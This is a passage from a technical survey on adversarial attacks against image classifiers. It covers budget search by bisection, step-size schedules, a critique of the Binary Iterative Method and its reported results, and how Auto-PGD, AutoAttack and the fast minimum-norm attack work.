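Iterative attacks can also break the condition, because changing ε changes the clipping and usually the step size, so the attack follows a different path. Suppose that the loss peaks when a single pixel has risen by 3, and that the model misclassifies the image only when the rise is between 2.9 and 3.1. BIM takes ten steps of 0.2ε. At ε = 3, each step is 0.6 and the fifth lands on 3. At ε = 4, each step is 0.8, and the attack ends up alternating between 2.4 and 3.2 and never changes the label. At ε = 5 it succeeds again. A search that starts at 1 and keeps doubling would try 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and fail every time.

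Real images have thousands of pixels and usually much wider regions of error, so such extreme cases should be rare. The AttackBench results support this, since BIM with the budget search found perturbations nearly as small as the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found.

### Safeguards

The easiest protection is to keep every success. A run at ε = 8/255 may change the label when the perturbation has reached only 5/255, and 5/255 is then the size to record. AttackBench monitors every image an attack passes to the model and saves the best adversarial example, even if the attack returns a different one or runs out of queries. The recorded size can also become the new upper end of the interval, which saves a few bisections.

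If an attack succeeds on an image at 3/255 and fails at 4/255, the tester should count it as successful at both, because the example found at 3/255 is also within the 4/255 budget. Measured robust accuracy then can't rise as ε increases.

Failures are less trustworthy than successes, and the search can't recover from a false failure early on. Suppose the attack in the ten-trial example could have succeeded at 3.4/255 but happened to fail at 4/255. Every later trial would test a value above 4/255, and the search would end just above it. The tester can repeat a failed trial with a new random start or more steps before accepting the result. For FGM, where extra trials take little compute, it is safer to try a coarse grid first and bisect only between the first success and the failure just below it.

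The search should also reach budgets so large that the attack can't reasonably fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot of accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. In AttackBench's L∞ tests on CIFAR-10, the search found a working budget for 99.9% of images with Foolbox's BIM and 97.6% with FGSM. The remaining 2.4% are failures of FGSM and don't show that those images are robust.

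### Changing the step size along with the budget

If α and T stay fixed while ε changes, the trials are not equally strong. With α = 0.01 and T = 40, BIM can move a pixel by at most 0.4, so all runs with ε above 0.4 are identical because the clip to the budget never takes effect. With ε = 0.005, a single step overshoots the budget, and the attack can only move each pixel between the two edges of its allowed range.

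The usual solution is to make α a fixed fraction of ε. The older version of Foolbox bisected ε and α together for BIM and PGD, keeping their ratio constant. The current version has no bisection option for BIM, but it still sets α relative to ε. The defaults are ten steps of 0.2ε for BIM, which gives αT = 2ε, and 40 steps of ε/30 for L∞ PGD, which gives αT ≈ 1.33ε.

Chen and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, as did *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images that reran PGD at each budget. These steps total exactly ε (αT = ε), so a pixel that takes even one step in the opposite direction can't reach the edge of the allowed range. Both searches may therefore have missed smaller budgets at which a longer run would have succeeded.

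Keeping the ratio of α to ε constant gives the attack the same reach relative to the budget, but its steps become less accurate as ε grows. A step of 0.2ε is 0.4/255 at ε = 2/255 and 6.4/255 at ε = 32/255, and the gradient is less reliable over the longer distance. To keep the accuracy as well, the tester has to hold α fixed and increase T in proportion to ε, so trials at large budgets take a lot of computation. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ratio constant during the search, then repeat the largest failed budget with a smaller α and a larger T. If that run succeeds, the search continues at smaller budgets.

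With a fixed amount of computation, more trials also mean a smaller T for each run. AttackBench allows 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so with ten trials each run gets about 100 steps, and with 20 it would get about 50. The older Foolbox defaults for BIM balanced the two badly, with 20 bisections but only ten steps per run. Halving an interval of 0.3 twenty times gives a resolution of about 0.0000003, although neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 0.004 apart. Seven halvings would have been enough, and the computation spent on the other 13 runs could have been used for more steps per run.

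### One budget per image or one for the whole test set

Searching image by image gives each image its own ε, whereas a robustness test usually applies one ε to every image. The per-image values can be used to work out the result of such a test. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images are 1/255, 2/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. At a budget of 4/255, the attack fools the model on three of the five images, so robust accuracy is 40%. The median smallest perturbation is 3/255, and fooling the model on all five images takes a budget of at least 12/255.

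*RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, builds its whole curve of attack success against ε this way. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend bisection for each image, which takes less computation than rerunning the attack at every budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also reports full curves instead of accuracy at a few chosen budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes the curve as the main tool of robustness evaluation and traces it with minimum-norm attacks.

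The area under the curve equals the average smallest perturbation, which is 4.8/255 for the five images. Rauber and colleagues define robustness as this average. The average can hide large differences between images, since one very robust image contributes half of the total here.

A success rate means little when the search can use any ε for each image, because a working attack should then always succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the perturbations instead, or setting a limit and counting anything larger as a failure. The 100% success rate for BIM in the study by Chen and colleagues therefore can't be compared with a success rate at a fixed ε of 8/255.

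Searching image by image is also awkward because most attack code applies the same ε to a whole batch. Of the libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib accepted a separate budget for each image in fixed-budget attacks. With the others, the tester has to process images one at a time or group those that need the same ε next.

The smallest perturbation is a poor choice for transferring an attack to another model, because it only just changes the source model's prediction. Chen and colleagues made targeted MNIST examples on an undefended network and tested them on one trained with defensive distillation. The iterative fast gradient attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Their elastic-net attack also transferred badly when it stopped at the decision boundary, but its success rate rose to nearly 99% when they required the target class's logit to exceed all the others by 50.

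## The Binary Iterative Method: halving the step each time

Goyal and Chaudhari proposed the Binary Iterative Method (BinIM) in July 2026. The attack takes one value of ε and halves its step length at each iteration.

### The proposal

Goyal and Chaudhari object that FGSM, BIM and VAM depend on an "ε-ball search" for good inputs and settings. They compare this to checking candidates one at a time and propose using divide and conquer, the principle behind bisection, instead.

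The comparison fits a person trying a grid of settings better than it fits the attacks. FGSM tries a single point, VAM takes a single step, and BIM follows the gradient, so none of them searches the ball one candidate at a time.

The algorithm itself is simple:

1. Start at the original image with a step size s equal to ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel by s in the direction of its derivative's sign.
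3. Halve s.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until the round has taken E steps.
5. Run further rounds and keep the best image.

As a formula, one round is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε / 2ᵏ) · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, y)), for k = 0, 1, …, E − 1

The first step is therefore exactly FGSM. With ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, the steps are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, followed by fractions that add up to less than 1, so the steps after the fifth can change a saved pixel by at most one brightness level. The user has no separate α to choose and hardly needs to think about the number of steps.

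### With one pixel, it is bisection

Suppose only one pixel can change, and the loss is concave in that pixel's value, with its maximum 2.7 above the original value. With ε = 8, BinIM moves the pixel to 8, then to 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75 above the original, and after ten steps it is at 2.703. BIM with steps of 1 would end up alternating between 2 and 3.

This works because the sign of the derivative gives the side on which the maximum lies. Say the maximum is no farther away than 2s, where s is the next step. A step of s towards it leaves a distance of at most s, which is twice the following step, so the same condition holds again. If the maximum is within 2ε of the original value, the error after E steps is at most

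ε · 2^(1−E)

or ε/512 after ten steps. Each gradient adds one binary digit of precision, so the logarithmic efficiency that Goyal and Chaudhari describe is real here. What it speeds up is finding the maximum of the loss along one line. It does nothing to find the best settings.

The argument extends to a whole image if the loss is a sum of separate concave functions, one for each pixel. Ten gradients would then bring all 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour photograph within ε/512 of their best values. In a neural network, however, the derivative for one pixel depends on the values of the others. BinIM may therefore rule out half of a pixel's range based on a sign computed while the other pixels were still far from their final values.

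### With two pixels, it can fail

The two-variable loss from the section on step size, −10(u − v)² − (u + v − 2)², shows how this happens. Its maximum is 0, at (1, 1). The attack starts at (0, 0.5) and may change each variable by up to 1, so BinIM's first step is 1.

| Step | Size | Point reached | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0.5) | −4.75 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, −0.5) | −24.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | −4.75 |
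| 3 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | (0.375, 0.375) | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | (0.4375, 0.4375) | −1.27 |
| 10 | 0.002 | (0.498, 0.498) | −1.01 |

BinIM converges to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is −1, while BIM with constant steps of 0.1 reaches −0.91. From the third step of BinIM onwards, both derivatives point towards the maximum, but each variable still has to rise by 0.75 and the remaining steps add up to only 0.25.

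After the first step, the attack could no longer reach the maximum, because that step lowered v and the maximum requires v to rise from 0.5 to 1. The first step has length ε, and all later steps in the round total less than ε, so a pixel that the first step lowers can never finish above its original value. One round of BinIM therefore keeps the sign that FGSM gives each pixel and adjusts only the size of the change. BIM can reverse those signs if αT is large enough.

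The exceptions are a pixel whose first derivative is exactly zero and one that starts near the end of its valid range, where clipping shortens its first step. Either can still end up higher or lower than it started. If u and v had to stay between 0 and 1, the first step in the example would stop at (1, 0), the second would land on (0.5, 0.5), and the rest would lead to (1, 1). The attack's success would then depend on where the values were clipped.

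How much this matters on real networks depends on how often the first gradient has the wrong sign. It could matter a great deal after catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's measurements of a collapsing network, the single-step direction became completely unrelated to the direction found by PGD. Such a network would be a good test for BinIM, although the attack might still succeed on some images because the network is vulnerable to shorter steps along the FGSM direction.

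The usual convergence checks don't detect the failure. Doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 changes the loss in the example by less than 0.01, because the later steps are tiny regardless of where the attack is.

### How fast the steps should shrink

Any schedule whose steps add up to a small finite total has the same basic problem as BinIM. Textbook schedules avoid it by using steps that shrink towards zero but have no limit on their total, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A geometric schedule in which each step is 70% as long as the one before still has a finite total, but it is larger than BinIM's. All three schedules below start with a step of 1 on the two-variable loss.

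| Schedule | Total length of ten steps | Tenth step | Loss after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve each time | 2.00 | 0.002 | −1.01 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 2.93 | 0.100 | −0.42 |
| Multiply by 0.7 each time | 3.24 | 0.040 | −0.03 |

The arithmetic in this example applies to any image, although one example isn't enough to rank the schedules in general. If the first step is ε and each later step is ρ times the one before, the later steps can total at most ερ/(1 − ρ). A pixel can end up on the other side of its original value only if this total is more than ε, which requires ρ to be greater than 1/2. To cross from one edge of the box to the other, it must move 2ε, which requires ρ to be above 2/3. Halving sets ρ to exactly 1/2, so if the first step has the wrong sign, the later steps can at most return the pixel to its original value.

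Schedules that shrink the step size more slowly can move farther, but they are less precise. Halving brings the step size down to ε/512 in ten steps, while a schedule of ε/t takes 512 steps and ε/√t takes 262,144.

Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Geometrically Decaying Step Size*, gives conditions under which geometric schedules reach the optimum. The proofs are for minimisation, but they also apply to an attack if the sign of the loss is reversed. They concern steps of a set length along the ordinary gradient. How fast the steps can safely shrink depends on a condition number between 0 and 1, which is the cosine of the largest angle between the step direction and the direction of the optimum. It is 1 if every step points straight at the optimum, and smaller if some steps point partly sideways.

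Kim's basic result allows each step to be √(1 − r²) times the length of the one before, for a condition number r of up to about 0.71. The two-variable loss has a condition number of 0.575, so the safe ratio is 0.82. With a suitable first step, ten normalised gradient steps are then guaranteed to end within 0.15 of the maximum. In a second theorem, Kim allows a ratio of exactly one half, but only when the condition number is 1 and the first step is half the distance to the optimum. The condition number is always 1 for a single pixel, because there is no sideways direction, but generally not for an image of many pixels.

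Kim's guarantee doesn't carry over to sign steps, which can fail under every schedule. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give a two-variable example. Written as a maximisation, the loss is

−c|u + v| − |u − v|, with c between 0 and 1

and its maximum is at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 1), the sign step always raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount, so u + v stays at 2 forever. The true gradient has a small part pointing towards (0, 0), and taking signs removes it. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that tuning the step size can't help. This loss has sharp creases, but *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) gives counterexamples to the convergence of sign steps on smooth, strongly convex functions too.

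### Clipping and repeated rounds

The pseudocode for BinIM has no projection back into the budget. If a pixel's derivative keeps the same sign throughout, the pixel moves by

ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε(1 − 2^(−E))

which is 1.998ε after ten steps. An attack labelled ε = 8/255 could therefore change pixels by almost 16/255. This isn't confined to a few unusual pixels. If the signs were completely random, the sizes of the changes would be spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, so about half the pixels would end up outside the budget. The root-mean-square change would be 1.15ε, compared with ε for FGSM.

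Clipping after every step, as BIM does, would fix this, but starting with a step of ε/2 is simpler. The steps then total less than ε, so clipping to the budget is unnecessary, and in one dimension the attack still finds any maximum within ε of the original value. It also needs one fewer step for the same precision.

BinIM involves no randomness, so if each round restarts from the original image with a step of ε, every round computes the same gradients and ends at the same image. Ten such rounds of ten steps use 100 gradients to produce the image that the first round produced with ten, and keeping the best of the ten images makes no difference.

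Running several rounds would be useful if something changed between them. Each round could use a random starting point, as in PGD, or a different first step, or it could start where the last one ended. On the two-variable loss, a second round that starts near (0.5, 0.5) with a step of 1 comes within about 0.002 of the maximum after two steps, because the larger step lets the attack move far again after halving had shrunk its steps. This version needs clipping to keep each variable within 1 of its original value, as the budget requires.

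### The ImageNet results

Goyal and Chaudhari tested the four attacks on 1,000 randomly sampled ImageNet images, with Inception V3 as the source model. Its accuracy under each attack was:

| Attack | Accuracy of Inception V3 |
|---|---|
| VAM | 62.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% |
| BIM | 2.52% |
| BinIM | 0.9% |

BinIM also produced very confident errors. In the most extreme cases, the model gave a wrong class a probability of 0.995, and the probability of the true class fell to about 2 in a billion. These cases show that the attack greatly increased the loss on its own source model, but not how well the examples work against other models.

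The main text doesn't give ε, α or T for any of the four attacks, which makes the ranking hard to interpret. The scores aren't enough to infer the missing budget either, because Kurakin and colleagues measured roughly 31–37% accuracy under FGSM at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and 35.6% would fit almost any of them.

The BIM figure is also odd, because 2.52% of 1,000 images is 25.2 images. Perhaps the program processed the images in batches of 16 and dropped the incomplete last batch, since 25 out of 992 is 2.52%. The decimal point may also be misplaced. An accuracy of 25.2% would be close to the 25.9% that Kurakin and colleagues measured for BIM at ε = 16, and BinIM would then have beaten a much weaker attack than the 2.52% figure suggests.

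If 2.52% is right, BinIM fooled the model on about 16 more images than BIM did. That is probably too many to put down to chance, but several things other than halving could account for it:

- Without clipping, BinIM's perturbations can be nearly twice as large as ε.
- BinIM may have used more gradients per image.
- BinIM keeps its best image, which some implementations of BIM don't.
- A different α or T might have improved BIM.

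A better step schedule also can't raise the success rate of a well-set BIM on an undefended network. Dong and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on every one of their test images with ten plain sign steps at ε = 16.

VAM may have scored poorly because its budget was too small. The project's code uses CleverHans, whose default L2 budget for VAM is tiny for images of this size, and saving the image to a file could round away much of the change. If Goyal and Chaudhari kept the default, the 62.8% is very weak evidence about VAM.

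### The transfer results

Goyal and Chaudhari also ran the altered images through two other networks, Inception V2 and ResNet V2 152. Inception V2 classified 85.5% of the clean images correctly and 88.2% of the FGSM images. The attack appears to have made the images easier to classify, which casts doubt on the other results.

Label leaking can produce this pattern, but it arises in networks trained on FGSM examples, and Goyal and Chaudhari describe these networks only as pre-trained. FGSM also normally lowers the accuracy of other networks, as transfer tests by Kurakin and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues showed.

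A very small budget could explain why FGSM did no damage, but not an improvement of 2.7 points. More likely causes are mistakes in the evaluation, such as swapped entries or different resizing for clean and altered images. FGSM is not a safe baseline for BinIM's transfer until someone finds the cause. The transfer results also lack entries for VAM, so they can't be used to rank all four attacks.

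The experiment shows only that BinIM, as Goyal and Chaudhari ran it, is a working white-box attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier, and that it fooled that classifier more often than their versions of the other three attacks. It doesn't show that halving the step caused the difference, or that BinIM would stay ahead at an equal budget.

### Large steps first, small steps later

The general idea of shrinking the step during an attack has better support than BinIM itself. Long early steps cross the box quickly, and short later ones stop the attack from jumping back and forth over a maximum.

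Earlier attacks also shortened their steps as they ran. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses two of them as baselines, both with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. GAMA-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and cuts them to a tenth at step 60 and again at step 85. The MD attack lowers its step smoothly from 2ε to zero over the first 50 steps, then repeats this from 2ε over the next 50. Their steps add up to about 125ε and 100ε, compared with 2ε for one round of BinIM, so a wrong early sign does them little harm. The MD attack's second stage also begins a new series of large steps, which is what BinIM's rounds should do.

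Shrinking steps can also improve transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) made adversarial examples on ResNet-18 with four decreasing step-size schedules. The schedules raised the success rate on other models by an average of 2.66 points (logarithmic), 2.75 (linear), 2.98 (power law) and 2.72 (exponential). Halving is a form of exponential decay, so these results are no reason to prefer it to the other schedules. Zhang and colleagues found a schedule that helped for each of seven attacks, but the best schedule varied by attack.

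The most recent evidence comes from Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*. With constant steps of ε/T, plain sign-step examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 37.1% of images with two iterations but only 15.5% with 20. They then changed the momentum attack so that the factor multiplying each pixel's accumulated gradient can fall during the run but never rise. With ε = 16/255, ten iterations and 1,000 images, this raised success from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 12.5% to 13.4% on a vision transformer. It lowered success on one of the defended models from 17.4% to 16.2%.

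These comparisons are much more informative than the BinIM scores because they match the budget and the number of iterations. However, the new attack's maximum step is also two to four times the usual ε/T, so longer steps may account for some of the gain. Tao and colleagues chose this range partly for its effect on transfer. Their convergence proof assumes a concave loss and an overall step size that falls as 1/√t, whereas the experiments keep the overall step size constant.

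BinIM might transfer reasonably well for a similar reason. Its first gradient determines half its total movement and the sign of nearly every pixel's change, so its examples should resemble those of FGSM, which overfits the source model less than BIM does. A fair test could easily confirm or refute this.

### A comparison that would settle it

To find out whether halving helps, a tester would vary only the step-size schedule. Every attack would use the same L∞ budget, loss, starting points and number of gradients per image, clip after each step, and return its best point. The schedules compared would include halving, a slower geometric decay such as multiplying the step by 0.7 each time, steps of ε/√t, and constant steps.

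The constant step must be chosen carefully, since a bad α would make any schedule look good by comparison. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* offers a reasonable starting point, setting α = 0.15ε for BIM in most experiments, with 20 iterations in white-box tests and 10 in transfer tests. In 20 iterations, BIM can move a pixel by 3ε, enough to cross the box. The tester should also try two or three other constant steps and choose among them using separate images. With the same 20 gradients, BinIM could run two rounds of ten, starting the second from a random point or from the end of the first.

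Adversarially trained networks would be the best targets, because iterative attacks on them have success rates far below 100% that often differ by a few points. Since all the attacks would use the same images, the tester could count the images on which only halving succeeds and those on which only constant steps succeed. If the counts were 30 and 28, the schedules would be practically equal. Counts of 30 and 3 would be good evidence for Goyal and Chaudhari's method.

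A transfer test would also need the L2 length of the perturbations, because BinIM and BIM can produce perturbations of very different overall size at the same L∞ budget.

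## Step sizes that respond to the attack's progress

BinIM halves its step after every iteration, whether or not the loss is still rising. This is a schedule fixed in advance, and a tester could write down every step size before the attack begins. An adaptive rule uses the losses recorded so far to decide whether to shorten the step. (AdaI-FGM, covered in the section on transfer, also adapts its steps, but to past gradients instead of the loss.)

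The two-variable example shows how an adaptive rule can help. BIM with steps of 0.1 ended up alternating between (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5), at a loss of −0.91. If the program halves the step to 0.05 once the loss stops improving, the next step from (0.5, 0.6) lands on (0.55, 0.55), and nine more lead along the ridge to the maximum at (1, 1). Landing exactly on the ridge is lucky, but the attack would have made progress anyway, because it shortens its steps only when the longer ones stop improving the loss.

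### How Auto-PGD works

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to fix three faults they saw in ordinary PGD: the step size is fixed, the method doesn't adapt to the number of iterations available, and it doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising.

Auto-PGD starts with α = 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box in one step. Each iteration computes an ordinary sign step and projects it into the allowed region, written here as P:

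z = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

The attack then moves three-quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous movement:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The very first step goes straight to z, since there is no previous movement to add. (For L2 budgets, the normalised gradient replaces the sign.)

The momentum term matters most while the steps are long. If a pixel has just moved from its original value to the upper edge of its interval, at +ε, and its derivative then turns negative, plain PGD with a step of 2ε would send it to the opposite edge, at −ε. Auto-PGD sends it to −0.25ε, so it also tests points inside the box.

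The program reviews the step size only at certain checkpoints. Their positions, as fractions of the iteration count T, start with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and continue with

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is therefore shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. The program rounds the positions up to whole iterations, so with T = 100 the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval gives the attack time to explore the box with large steps.

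At a checkpoint, the program halves α if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the program did not halve α there.

The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it started, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, but the attack makes no progress.

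After halving, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there with the shorter step.

### A short run

With T = 25, the first four checkpoints fall at iterations 6, 11, 15 and 18. The losses below are invented, and the original image has a loss of 0.4.

| Iterations | α | Losses | Steps that raised the loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2ε | 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4, 1.0 | 3 of 6 | Halve (condition 1) |
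| 7–11 | ε | 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 5 of 5 | Keep |
| 12–15 | ε | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 3 of 4 | Halve (condition 2) |
| 16–18 | ε/2 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 3 of 3 | Keep |

After each halving of the step size, the attack uses the next iteration to return to the best point found so far, so iteration 7 has the same loss as iteration 3, and iteration 16 the same loss as iteration 11. The return counts as a rise if the loss was lower just before it.

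In the third row, the loss drops to 1.6, then climbs steadily without getting back to 2.0. Three rises out of four satisfy the 75% rule, but the best loss hasn't changed since iteration 11, so the program halves the step.

By iteration 18, α has gone from 2ε to ε/2. BinIM would have halved its step 18 times by then.

### Comparison with fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 models from the section on step size. The six versions used the three fixed steps tested there, each with and without Auto-PGD's momentum term, again with five starts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the models.

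This comparison is demanding because a tester would have to run all six versions to find the best one for a given model. The table shows some of the results, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Best of six fixed-step versions | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.3% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Fast one-step training, MNIST | 86.3% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
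| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| "Free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 57.3% | 62.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 36.5% |

On the four adversarially trained models, Auto-PGD does 0.2 to 1.6 points better. It does 5 to 7 points worse on the last two models, where the best fixed step was 2ε. According to Croce and Hein, most of the cases where it did worse were on models like these, whose gradients are unreliable for guiding the attack. Auto-PGD also starts with a step of 2ε but shortens it when the loss rises too rarely, and on these models keeping the long step would have worked better.

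The rule's main benefit is that nobody has to guess α. On the "free" model, a bad guess could have overstated robust accuracy by 5 points.

Auto-PGD also adjusts to the length of the run. In tests on four models with runs of 25 to 1,000 iterations, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss, because they spent more iterations exploring.

### A loss that ignores scale

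An adaptive step size is no help if the loss is flat. Croce and Hein therefore paired Auto-PGD with the loss from the section on step size that rescaling the logits doesn't affect. They call it the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one.

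The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the numerator and denominator would be equal for every correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and can't test a two-class model.

On average over the 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain logit difference and 48.5% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while replacing the best fixed-step version with Auto-PGD lowered it by 1 to 2 points for any given loss.

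A targeted version of DLR is stronger still on most data sets. It targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On the feature-scattering model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 62.0% with cross-entropy, 49.0% with untargeted DLR and 37.3% with targeted DLR. The targeted version uses nine runs per image instead of five, but the extra runs alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

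### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, against nine classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, which changes the image by random search and uses only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

The first three use 100 iterations per run. The two Auto-PGD attacks therefore take up to 1,000 gradients per image.

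Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail in different ways. In their tests on 49 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was at worst 89 points behind the best of the four, Square Attack was 70 points behind and FAB was 59. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

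Researchers still used it in 2026, for example in Pan's comparison of fast training methods, although *Adversarial Frontiers* prefers minimum-norm attacks.

### What "parameter-free" leaves to the user

Auto-PGD has many parameters, including the initial step size of 2ε, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the three numbers that determine when the checkpoints occur. Croce and Hein used the same values of these for every model and data set. The user still chooses the norm, the budget ε, the iteration count, the loss and the number of restarts.

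The norm and ε are part of the threat model, but the other three are search settings that can still ruin an evaluation.

The iteration count T sets both when the attack stops and when its checkpoints occur. With T = 1,000, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the first 100 iterations all use steps of 2ε. Stopping this run after 100 iterations therefore gives a much weaker search than setting T = 100 from the start. To check whether more iterations would help, a tester has to rerun the attack with a larger T.

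The choice of loss may explain why two implementations of Auto-PGD scored so differently in AttackBench. On ImageNet under L∞, the AdvLib library's version scored 97.0 out of 100, and the original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues observed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and that the original ran with cross-entropy. The loss may not be the whole explanation, since the original code was among the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with a score of 97.5.

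More restarts can hurt when the total computation is limited, as they did in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of Auto-PGD.

### Adjusting the budget during the run

Auto-PGD works within a fixed ε. To find the smallest successful perturbation, a tester would normally run it inside an outer search like the one described earlier, with a new run for each ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) combines the search and the attack in a single loop. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) changes ε after every gradient step, according to whether the current image fools the model.

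FMN uses the margin m, the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong logit. The attack tries to lower m, and the model is wrong when m is negative. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute m and its gradient at the current image.
2. If no point so far has fooled the model, set ε to the size of the current perturbation plus m / ‖∇m‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an Lp budget.
3. If an earlier point fooled the model but the current one doesn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
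4. If the current point fools the model, save it if it is the smallest success so far. Then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or use the size of the smallest success if that is lower.
5. Move a distance α along the normalised gradient, in the direction that lowers m. Project the result to the new ε and clip it to the valid pixel range.

The formula in line 2 estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the model as linear. For the three-pixel classifier from the section on FGM, m is 0.6 and the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Under L∞, q is 1 and the gradient's L1 norm is 3.5, so the estimate is 0.6/3.5 = 0.171. The estimate is exact here because the classifier is linear. In a deep network it may be wrong, but FMN recalculates it at every step until the attack first succeeds.

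From then on, ε moves up and down around the smallest value that works. If γ is 0.05 and the attack succeeds at 10/255, the next limit is 9.5/255. A second success lowers it to 9.03/255, and a failure there raises it to 9.48/255. Bisection can't recover in this way from a false failure. When ε changes, FMN also keeps its current perturbation instead of starting a new run.

Only ε responds to the attack's progress. The step size α and the factor γ both shrink along a cosine curve that depends only on the iteration number:

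γₖ = γ_end + ½(γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K))

where k is the current iteration and K the total. The formula for α is the same. In the main experiments, K was 1,000, γ started at 0.05 or 0.3, and α started at 10, 100 or 1,000 for L∞ attacks. These values of α look absurd for pixels between 0 and 1, but α is the Euclidean length of the step. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a step of length 10 changes a typical value by 0.18, far more than the usual L∞ budget of 0.031. The projection then cuts most of the changes back to ε, so the early steps are close to sign steps.

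Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with other minimum-norm attacks by the median size of the smallest perturbation each found. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with settings tuned separately for each image, FMN's L1 median was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for the two other attacks. Its L∞ median was 0.032, practically the same as theirs. With one setting for all the images, the L∞ medians were 0.034 for FMN and 0.038 and 0.044 for the others, so FMN's results worsened least without individual tuning. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, FMN did worse than one of the other attacks (0.357 against 0.336), which Pintor and colleagues attributed to noisy gradients and flat regions around the images.

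They also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two undefended ImageNet networks, choosing each attack's step size on 20 images. FMN's success rate was 7 to 9 points higher under L1 and 4 to 5 points higher under L2. Under L∞, it was 4 points higher on one network and tied on the other. The L∞ budget was 0.0004, about a tenth of the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can store, so saving these images to such a file would erase the perturbations.

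The user chooses FMN's starting values of α and γ. *HO-FMN* (2024), which the next section covers, automates their tuning. At its default settings, FMN ranked outside the top five in AttackBench's L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, while Foolbox's BIM with an outer search over ε came third.

### Searching for a step size before the attack

Another approach is to find a good step size by trial and then keep it fixed. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) needed this in *D2B* because their attack limits changes inside the network instead of changes to pixels. They record how each neuron's activation in a chosen internal layer is distributed over the training images, then use a steep penalty to discourage any activation from moving too far within its own distribution. A small change to the image can produce a large change in an activation, so a step size that stays within the limit in one network may exceed it in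 another.

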